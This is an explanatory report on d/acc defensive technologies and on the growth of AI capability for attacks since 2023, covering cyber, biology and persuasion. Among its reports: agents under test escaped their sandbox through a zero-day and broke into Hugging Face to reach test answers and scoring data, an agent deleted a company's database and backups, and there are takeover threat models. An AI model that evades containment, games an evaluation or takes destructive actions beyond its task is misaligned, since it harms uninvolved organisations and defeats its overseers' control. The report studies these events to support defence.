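# Progress of defensive technologies against AI threats since 2023

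## The technologies d/acc asked for and the threats they answer

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a programme for deciding which technologies the world should develop faster. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in a 10,000-word essay in November 2023. Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets in general.

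Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared much of that enthusiasm for technology. He argued that delaying it does great harm, and that the past century's gains in life expectancy far exceed the losses from even its wars and famines. But he disagreed about which direction technology should take, because some technologies reduce the damage that others do, and companies in pursuit of profit will not reliably build them. He drew his examples from environmental policy. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved so much because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

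Under the programme, a technology should help people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them, without handing new power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defence and decentralization, and also for democracy and "differential". "Differential" comes from an older idea, differential technology development, which University of Oxford researchers set out in 2022. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up everything.

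### Offence and defence

The offence-defence balance is the difficulty of attacking something compared with the difficulty of protecting it. Buterin illustrates it with Switzerland, where he argues that power can stay with the cantons and large questions can be settled by referendum in large part because the mountains make the country hard to invade. He argues that the open Eurasian steppe, which lacked this protection, produced the opposite kind of politics.

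Technology, like terrain, can shift the balance between attack and defence. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to find individual hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. Buterin therefore thinks people have less need of a powerful protector where defence is easy.

He admits that sorting technologies by this test is sometimes awkward. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, while he thinks nuclear power favours neither side. The same tool can also play different roles at different times. Software that finds security flaws helps whichever side gets it first, attackers or defenders.

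### The four fields of the 2023 essay

Buterin sorted defensive technologies into four fields. Two concern the physical world, one at the scale of buildings and supply lines and the other at the scale of microbes. The other two concern information, and they differ in how easily people can agree who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where the attacker is obvious, such as a thief emptying a stranger's account. Buterin used the term info-defence for tools that address cases where people agree much less, such as who is spreading falsehoods in a political argument.

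Buterin thought resilient infrastructure was a more underrated form of large-scale physical defence than missile shields. He argued that broken supply chains, rather than the blast and initial radiation, would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war. Satellite internet had kept Ukraine connected during Russia's invasion, and he wanted more equipment like it, as well as ways for people to live comfortably without long international supply lines.

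The biological list is longer and more practical, since much of it describes projects that already had funding in 2023. It includes far-UVC lamps, air filters, better ventilation and cheap air-quality testers, which are meant to make air safer as nineteenth-century engineers made water safer to defeat cholera. The lamps emit ultraviolet light near 222 nanometres, which inactivates airborne microbes and barely penetrates skin or eyes. For catching outbreaks early, Buterin named inexpensive molecular tests, wastewater monitoring for pathogens, and EPIWATCH, which looks for signs of epidemics in openly available data. He also wanted open-source vaccines that laboratories anywhere could check and manufacture, and mentioned two such efforts, RaDVaC and PopVax.

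For this part, he set a deadline of one month from the start of a pandemic. By then, a detection system should have raised the alarm, and people around the world should have a vaccine or other preventive drug, made locally and taken as a mist or nasal spray. No other item in the four lists has a target this easy to check.

Cyber defence begins with hardened devices. Phones now contain separate security chips that can stay safe when the rest of the phone is compromised. Browsers confine each application so that it cannot read arbitrary files, and operating systems such as GrapheneOS and QubesOS add further protection. Buterin thought computer security was in a terrible state but better than its reputation. He pointed out that anyone able to hack the owners' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it had not been stolen in over a decade.

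The rest of the cyber list is cryptography, especially zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buterin gives the example of a passport, which contains data authenticated by the government's digital signature. Software on the owner's phone can use that signature to prove to a website that the owner is a citizen of a given country and has not registered before, without identifying the owner.

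The "not registered before" part guards against the Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many accounts to pose as a crowd, which can swing an online vote or make a fringe opinion look popular. For people who have no identity document, or do not want to use one, Buterin suggested blockchains as a fallback, because a fake crowd becomes expensive when every account costs money. At the time, Zupass, his main working example of zero-knowledge credentials, had served only hundreds of residents at Zuzalu, a temporary community, and thousands of ticket holders at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference.

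For info-defence, Buterin singled out Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) through which users attach corrections and context to other people's posts. Its bridging algorithm ranks notes higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them, so a large faction cannot push a note through by numbers alone. He hoped to see something similar built into browsers, where it could cover the whole internet.

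Prediction markets were Buterin's other main example. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a running estimate of its probability. During the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, Buterin found that such a market helped him judge which of the hourly revelations mattered. He said the weakness of these markets is that few people trade on anything but the most prominent questions, and he proposed AI traders as a remedy.

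### How the defences came to answer AI

Buterin did not draw up these lists mainly with AI in mind. He thought the technologies on them would be worth pursuing even if fears about AI proved unfounded, and he conceded that they left open what to do about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). He linked them to this threat in January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), which considered the possibility that such AI was only five years away.

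Buterin considered two emergency measures: legal liability for the harm AI does, and a mechanism in industrial AI chips that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He regarded both as stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A delay is useful only if people use it to build something more lasting, and he looked to defensive technology for that.

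Buterin described three ways an AI could take over the world and matched each to a defence. It could hack our computers, which calls for cyber defence. It could create a "super-plague", which calls for biological defence. Or it could persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for info-defence. He matched none of these threats to large-scale physical defence. Sturdy supply lines would help people through almost any disaster, but they would not block any of the three attacks. The technologies to judge against AI threats are therefore those of the other three fields.

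A criminal group or an army could take any of these routes with AI's help, so none of them requires a machine with aims of its own. Buterin considered militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe. But a machine acting alone is easier to picture than it was in 2023, because AI agents are now in ordinary use. An agent is a program that receives a goal and works towards it, running commands and choosing its next step without a person's approval each time. In *Essays*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), writing with Barath Raghavan, describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026. While trying to solve it, the agent deleted the company's database and every backup. Buterin had advised building AI as a tool under a person's direction and avoiding highly autonomous agents.

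Some of the most important defences against these threats are missing from the 2023 lists. Buterin's January 2025 essay made formal verification a priority. This means writing a mathematical proof, checked step by step by a computer, that a program meets a written specification. Buterin said it would protect both Ethereum and the wider world from cyberattack, including attack by a superintelligent AI. By September 2025 he was also asking for formally verified hardware, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin says blockchain privacy is critical to humanity’s future*.

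Vitalik Buterin wrote about biometric proof of personhood in a July 2023 essay, before d/acc had a name. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account. The biometric kind takes that evidence from the body, for instance from an iris scan. It belongs partly to cyber defence, because it uses cryptography, and partly to information defence, because fake accounts in large numbers are mostly a means of persuasion.

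### How the defences should work together

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) gives the fullest account of how these technologies might stop an AI. It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens by 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are.

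Buterin guessed that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four. Quickly notifying infected people, who would then stay at home, might cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18. Buterin put the total at perhaps 10 to 20, enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

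That is true only near the top of his range. An outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Textbook estimates say each measles case causes about twelve to eighteen more in a population without immunity, so measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. The multiplication also depends on the clean air and the tests reaching nearly everyone, since a lamp protects only the people in the same room.

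The same essay added sequencing that can recognise a new virus, which the 2023 list had only approached through wastewater testing. PCR, the standard laboratory method, cannot do this because it copies only genetic sequences that the tester already knows. Buterin argued that with enough sequencing in place, a weapon that spreads quietly could hardly reach the whole world unnoticed.

The biological defences fail if an attacker can switch the sensors off or convince people that they need no protection, so they depend on the other two. Buterin acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking. A powerful bug-finder would do great harm in the short term if only attackers had it, but once developers have it too, they can find flaws before they release the software. His evidence that carefully written code is already improving was thin, since it was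 a trend line from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, but the argument about the bug-finder does not depend on it.

He had less to offer against persuasion. He wanted a more fragmented information landscape, and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and protect their interests. He called the existing examples, such as a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumours on the user's phone, "scattered pilots". Since universal adoption would be very hard in the time available, he suggested starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers in key positions.

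Buterin agreed that many of his countermeasures were feasible but unrealistic to deploy quickly in the world of 2025. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as the scenario supposes, it will also help people install the lamps and sensors.

### The progress Buterin claimed

Buterin's January 2025 essay opens with a list of what had gone well in d/acc's first year. He reported progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, and growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air. He wrote that Community Notes was "continuing to shine", that prediction markets had had a breakout year as a source of information, and that zero-knowledge proofs had come into use in government identity schemes and social media. The list also includes open-source medical imaging tools.

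These claims are of different kinds. Recognition that indoor air matters is a change of opinion, and a building owner who recognises it may still not improve the ventilation. A breakout year for prediction markets might mean more trading, better forecasts, or only more attention from journalists. The list has no figures for how many people any of the technologies protected or how much harm they prevented. It also omits far-UVC and wastewater surveillance, both prominent in 2023. Later in the essay, Buterin conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary, which he considered a serious drawback because it reduces public trust in them.

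Buterin's January 2025 list remains his most specific public claim about how far the defences have come, and he has not gone through the technologies one by one since. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay from late November, Buterin (2026) argues against letting a few well-meaning AI companies race ahead so that they can make the technology safe before others catch up. He still wants widespread defences and cryptographic checks, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported, but the essay is about who should control advanced AI.

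## How to compare the spread of defences with the growth of threats

Figures of the kind missing from Buterin's list are scarce for most of these technologies. Researchers usually measure offensive capability, or what an attacker can do with AI's help, by scoring AI models on a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. The makers of a defence usually count its users, or the buildings and websites that have it. Neither number measures harm, because either can double without any change in how many attacks happen or how many are stopped.

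Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced a Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks AI models by their ability to attack computer systems. Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber services to the US government, found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an intrusion into a real network by itself. This is good evidence of what attackers could do, but their actual attacks may be less sophisticated. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), Sanabria wrote that he had seen little sign that attackers commonly use AI to create zero-days, which are attacks through flaws the software's developers do not yet know about. His best guess was that flaws known for years still work well enough for attackers.

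### A ladder of evidence

Five levels of evidence separate a promising device from one that has made people safer:

1. Laboratory: the defence works under conditions that its designers control.
2. Field: it works in an ordinary building, network or online forum.
3. Some adoption: people outside the trials use it regularly.
4. Majority coverage: it protects most of the people, places or systems at risk.
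5. Reduced harm: infections, thefts or false beliefs fall, and a comparison with places that lack the defence gives good reason to think it caused the fall.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. This single case does not show how many other attempts succeeded elsewhere.

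A defence does not have to go through these stages in order. A popular one may cover most of a population before anyone checks whether it works, and an effective one may reduce harm in a few hospitals and spread no further. Few defences have reached the last stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that many measures to help societies withstand harm from AI were at an early stage or had never been systematically evaluated.

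Attacks can go on the same ladder. A benchmark score is a laboratory result, an intrusion by a criminal is a field result, and stolen money is harm. Comparing a laboratory attack with a defence's real-world record overstates the attacker's strength, while comparing last year's thefts with a laboratory defence understates it.

### Efficacy, coverage and response time

Efficacy is how much harm a defence prevents where it is in use. Coverage is the share of at-risk people, places or systems that it protects. Response time is the time between a threat appearing and the defence working against it.

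A defence needs all three, because a failure in one can cancel the others. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and lacked multi-factor authentication, an old and well-understood defence that asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone.

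Response time matters most for defences that someone has to make or install after the threat appears. A germicidal lamp that is already running can work before anyone detects a new virus, but a vaccine against that virus has to be designed first. If infections double every five days, there will be 64 times as many after 30 days as at the start.

Another comparison is between how quickly defenders fix software flaws and how quickly attackers exploit them. Healey and Jain (2025) collected figures for both in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*. The security company Cobalt found that firms' median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37. Google found that the time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, so the 37 days and the five days can't be compared directly, but on these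 numbers defenders became about three times as fast and attackers about twelve times as fast.

### A worked example

Suppose that each person with a new disease infects two others on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Suppose also that some measure removes 80 percent of transmission wherever people install it, and that a share c of all transmission happens in those places. Then:

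R = 2(1 − 0.8c)

At 5 percent coverage, R is 1.92. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infections would include about 680 people instead of 1,024. That is a third fewer, but the outbreak still grows and takes only about 6 percent longer to reach any given size, which adds about four days to a ten-week spread. At 50 percent coverage, R is 1.2 and the tenth round includes about six people. The outbreak shrinks only when coverage exceeds 62.5 percent, which brings R below 1.

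Wider coverage cannot always make up for limited efficacy. If each case caused five others, the same measure would have to cover all transmission just to hold R at 1. A measles case causes twelve or more others, so R would still be at least 2.4 with full coverage. This is why Buterin's plan combined several partial defences whose effects multiply.

The formula generously assumes that the measure works equally well wherever people install it, that it is running before the outbreak starts, and that nobody who escapes infection at school catches the disease from the same person on the bus home. It also assumes that people do not change their behaviour, that too few have recovered for immunity to slow the spread, and that people from covered and uncovered places mix. If 65 percent of transmission is covered, the average R is 0.96, but cases in unprotected cities will keep doubling if all the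 coverage is in other cities and few people travel between the two groups.

The c in the formula is also a share of transmission, not of buildings. Five percent of a country's rooms might account for far more than 5 percent of its infections if they are crowded and stuffy, or far less if they are offices that already had good ventilation. It is impossible to tell which is the case from a count of installed devices.

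### What happens when both sides invest

Partial coverage can be worth even less against a human attacker than against a virus, because a human looks for the place that the defence leaves open. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an army can march round the shorter one. In 1940 Germany invaded France past the end of the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

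Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. Older definitions treated this balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needs to spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million should beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a function that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. From it they derive two measures, the spending ratio at which the attacker reaches a chosen level of success and the attacker's expected success at a chosen ratio. Both measures can change as the two sides invest more.

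Their model of hacking shows how. A program contains N undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, the defenders find D, and the attacker can use only those that the defenders have missed. The expected number, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N, is:

S = A(N − D)/N

Suppose a piece of software has ten flaws, and an attacker and the defenders put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds one, the attacker will have, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defenders missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later, and better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect.

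That is encouraging for d/acc in the long run, but the model leaves out a lot. It has a single round of searching and no new flaws, while real programs acquire new ones with every update. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated; if they use similar tools and find the same flaws, the defenders do better. It also omits coverage and response time, because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defenders know about it. In practice, somebody has to write a correction, called a patch, and install it on every machine.

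*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result is useful only if organisations actually invest in defence. Leading technology companies can be relied on to do so, but attackers who invest will gain against targets that do not, at any scale.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a second theoretical model, which compares how much an additional unit of AI helps each side. In the model, part of the attacker's AI works by wearing down the defender's AI, so it has more to wear down as the defender installs more. A defender who starts with the advantage can therefore lose some of it by investing more. The two models point to opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what an attacker can do to a finished defence. A corrected flaw stays corrected, but an AI filter for suspicious emails may stop working once attackers learn to get round it. Heavy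 spending on filters is then less worthwhile than heavy spending on corrections.

The phrase "offence-defence balance" has other meanings too, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of an overall verdict, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets that aim separately for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, which at least lets readers look for progress in one field at a time.

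### Frameworks and indices

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to measure. It traces a chain from the development of an AI system, through its spread and use, to a first harm and then to wider damage. Society can make the harmful use harder, block the first harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a company facing criminals who write deceptive emails with AI could hide its employees' contact details, train them to recognise such emails, or plant false documents so that a thief gets less from a break-in.

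The chain is helpful because each defence acts on a particular link. Bernardi and colleagues place proof of humanity on social media at the first of these points, since it makes fake accounts harder to create, and Community Notes at the second, since it may stop voters from believing something false. The number of fake accounts would therefore be a fair test of proof of humanity but a poor test of Community Notes. They recommend monitoring whether such measures work once adopted, but they make no claims about the merits of their examples and do not score them.

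*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how exposed a country is to harm, how well it could cope immediately after an attack, and what it is doing to adapt over the longer term. The team tried the framework on Australia but did not attempt an overall score. Without an agreed ideal or comparable results for other countries, they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough. The Global Health Security Index gave them useful detail on biological risks, but they found no cybersecurity index that gave similar detail.

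Some of their indicators are close to what a comparison needs, such as the rate at which organisations install patches. Others are loose proxies, such as the number of users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the supply of security specialists. Most record resources and policies, so a stockpile of medicine counts in a country's favour even if nobody could distribute it in time. The framework also leaves out persuasion, one of the three threats that Buterin wanted defences to meet.

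Surveys are easier to repeat every year, but they measure opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces one by the World Economic Forum, which asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought they were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A confident answer may mean that the country is well protected or that the respondent is badly informed. In the survey's 2026 edition, 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year.

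Healey and Jain come closest to measuring the balance between defences and threats. Their framework, part of a project at Columbia University, has indicators for how hard attackers must work, how flawed software is, and how much damage results. By mid-2025 the first two had improved. The typical time intruders went undetected had fallen from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen, and the share of scanned applications free of the most common serious flaws had risen from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent. Yet the median loss per incident was fifteen times what it had been in 2008. The largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely, as one would expect if good defences reached only those able to pay for them.

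The same indicator can often be interpreted as progress by either attackers or defenders. Google observed 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. The increase could mean that attackers had become stronger, or that defenders had closed the easier routes and forced them to use expensive ones. Healey and Jain favour the second explanation, and they also interpret attackers' greater speed as a sign of defenders' progress. But if defenders were winning, losses should eventually fall, and they had not fallen on most of Healey and Jain's measures.

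The website Zero Day Clock tracks the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first exploit for it. It reported a fall from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique by someone who works on a competing database, found the site inconsistent about whether it measures the time to the first available exploit or to the first real attack. Few people recorded attacks systematically in the early years, and the standard catalogue of flaws often lists them later than they became public. Such date errors can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. For 2024, the site counted 320 zero-days and the competing database counted 89. A researcher at VulnCheck, one of the site's own data suppliers, confirmed the problem with dates to Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The fall may be real,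 but its size is doubtful, and the site does not track how quickly people install patches.

### Counts that mislead

Much of the data on defences comes from companies that sell them. The figures above for flawed applications come from Veracode, which scans software for its customers, and firms that pay for scanning are probably more careful than the rest. Healey and Jain argue that policymakers can be more confident when several data sets agree. That is true if the errors in the data sets are unrelated. If every security company has mainly careful customers, the data sets will agree, but all of them will make defences look better than they are.

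Sign-ups and purchases are poor measures of use. Someone may create a digital identity to collect a reward and never open it again, and a school may own an air purifier that teachers switch off because of the noise. Even regular use may not provide protection if other parts of the system are missing. For example, a digital proof that someone is human doesn't keep bots out of a forum that doesn't require it, however many people have one. Coverage should also be measured as a share of the people or places at risk, a figure that announcements of user totals tend to omit.

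The absence of a disaster is the hardest evidence to interpret. The Columbia team, writing in Lawfare, counts a longer average time between catastrophes as one sign of success, but several catastrophes have to happen before anyone can calculate an average. If a type of attack happens at random, on average once a decade, the chance of three years without one is 74 percent, even with no new defences. Three such years since 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that d/acc's technologies were working.

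Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, after Western intelligence agencies warned about AI, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. The patches may have worked, attackers may not yet have taken up the new tools, or they may have broken in unnoticed. Comparing break-ins at organisations that installed the patches promptly with those at similar organisations that did not would help to separate these explanations. Ordinary break-ins, unlike catastrophes, are common enough for this comparison.

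## What AI has added to attackers' abilities since 2023

Since 2023, AI models have become much better at breaking into computers, answering questions about dangerous biology, and changing people's minds, the three abilities Buterin worried about. They have also become better at imitating real people, which needs separate treatment because thieves already profit from it. Of these four abilities, only hacking and impersonation have produced much documented harm.

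### Hacking in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and half by 2025.

AISI also measures how long a task a model can handle, judged by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80 percent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

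The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could not measure the models' limit. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also capped the amount of text a model could process, which keeps results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The research firm Lyptus still found a similar trend, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

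Short tasks leave out much of a real intrusion, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

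Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It cautions that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra discovered and exploited zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used programs and mobile systems.

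Safeguards on closed models matter less once open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have similar abilities. The most capable open-weight model in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays about the same as it was for GLM-5.2, attackers could have a model similar to GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, by the middle of 2027.

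### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in an isolated environment and with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then targeted Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the answers to the test.

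METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took a somewhat different view of the agents' goal. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The compromise took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had detected and announced it by 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network only on 19 July.

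Hugging Face's defenders also used language models, which helped flag the intrusion and then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models that the team tried first blocked the work, because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. This slowed the team down, and it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running with reduced restrictions.

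This field result shows that AI agents can find and use zero-days against live systems. It is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who have neither an AI company's computing budget nor its unreleased models. State-backed hackers have already used AI deliberately. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

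### Software flaws and weakened cryptography

People are also finding far more flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, but according to Zero Day Clock, such totals have also grown because more organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws.

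VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the share was about 1 percent in July for flaws discovered by AI. Even if the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles, here from roughly 700 to 1,400.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google's narrower count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about two-thirds more per month, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google attributes the increase mainly to faster exploitation of serious flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in zero-days.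 It suspects that AI helps attackers study a patch to work out what it fixes, which would make it more dangerous to install patches late.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such weaknesses are harder to deal with than ordinary flaws, because every product that uses the affected method may have to switch to another. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical and as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods, and both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

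Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the discoveries are because the companies have not named the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December that are hard to reconcile. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

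The news is awkward for d/acc, because much of Buterin's list of cyber defenses is cryptography. He had also been reassured that most cryptocurrency had not been stolen. The joint statement leaves open whether the weaknesses extend to the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

### Biology

Uplift is the extra success an attacker gains from AI compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. Measuring it takes an experiment with people, because a high score on a biology test shows only that a model can answer biology questions.

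*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an early OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helps people answer questions about biological threats. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students took part, some using only the internet and others using GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

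Models' scores then rose quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, chosen to require experience as well as book knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. They averaged 22 percent. OpenAI's o3, a model now several generations old, scored 44 percent and outscored 94 percent of the virologists.

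*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

AI made much less difference in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. They attempted five tasks that together modeled laboratory work with viruses. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group (about five).

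The trial does not rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a combined estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to how much the much stronger models of late 2026 could help a novice. The result was probably weak because experiments often fail for physical reasons that beginners do not notice and so cannot ask about.

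No publicly confirmed biological attack has involved material help from AI. Biological attacks were very rare before AI, so this is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Persuasion

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues* (Bai et al., 2023) found that messages written by GPT-3 changed people's opinions about as much as messages written by ordinary people. Both kinds of message shifted opinions by only a few points on a 100-point scale.

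By 2026 AI was outperforming professionals at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling, because giving away money takes more conviction than changing a survey answer.

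An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), helps to explain how AI does this. It involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and training them to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 percent. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

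Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) obtained a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

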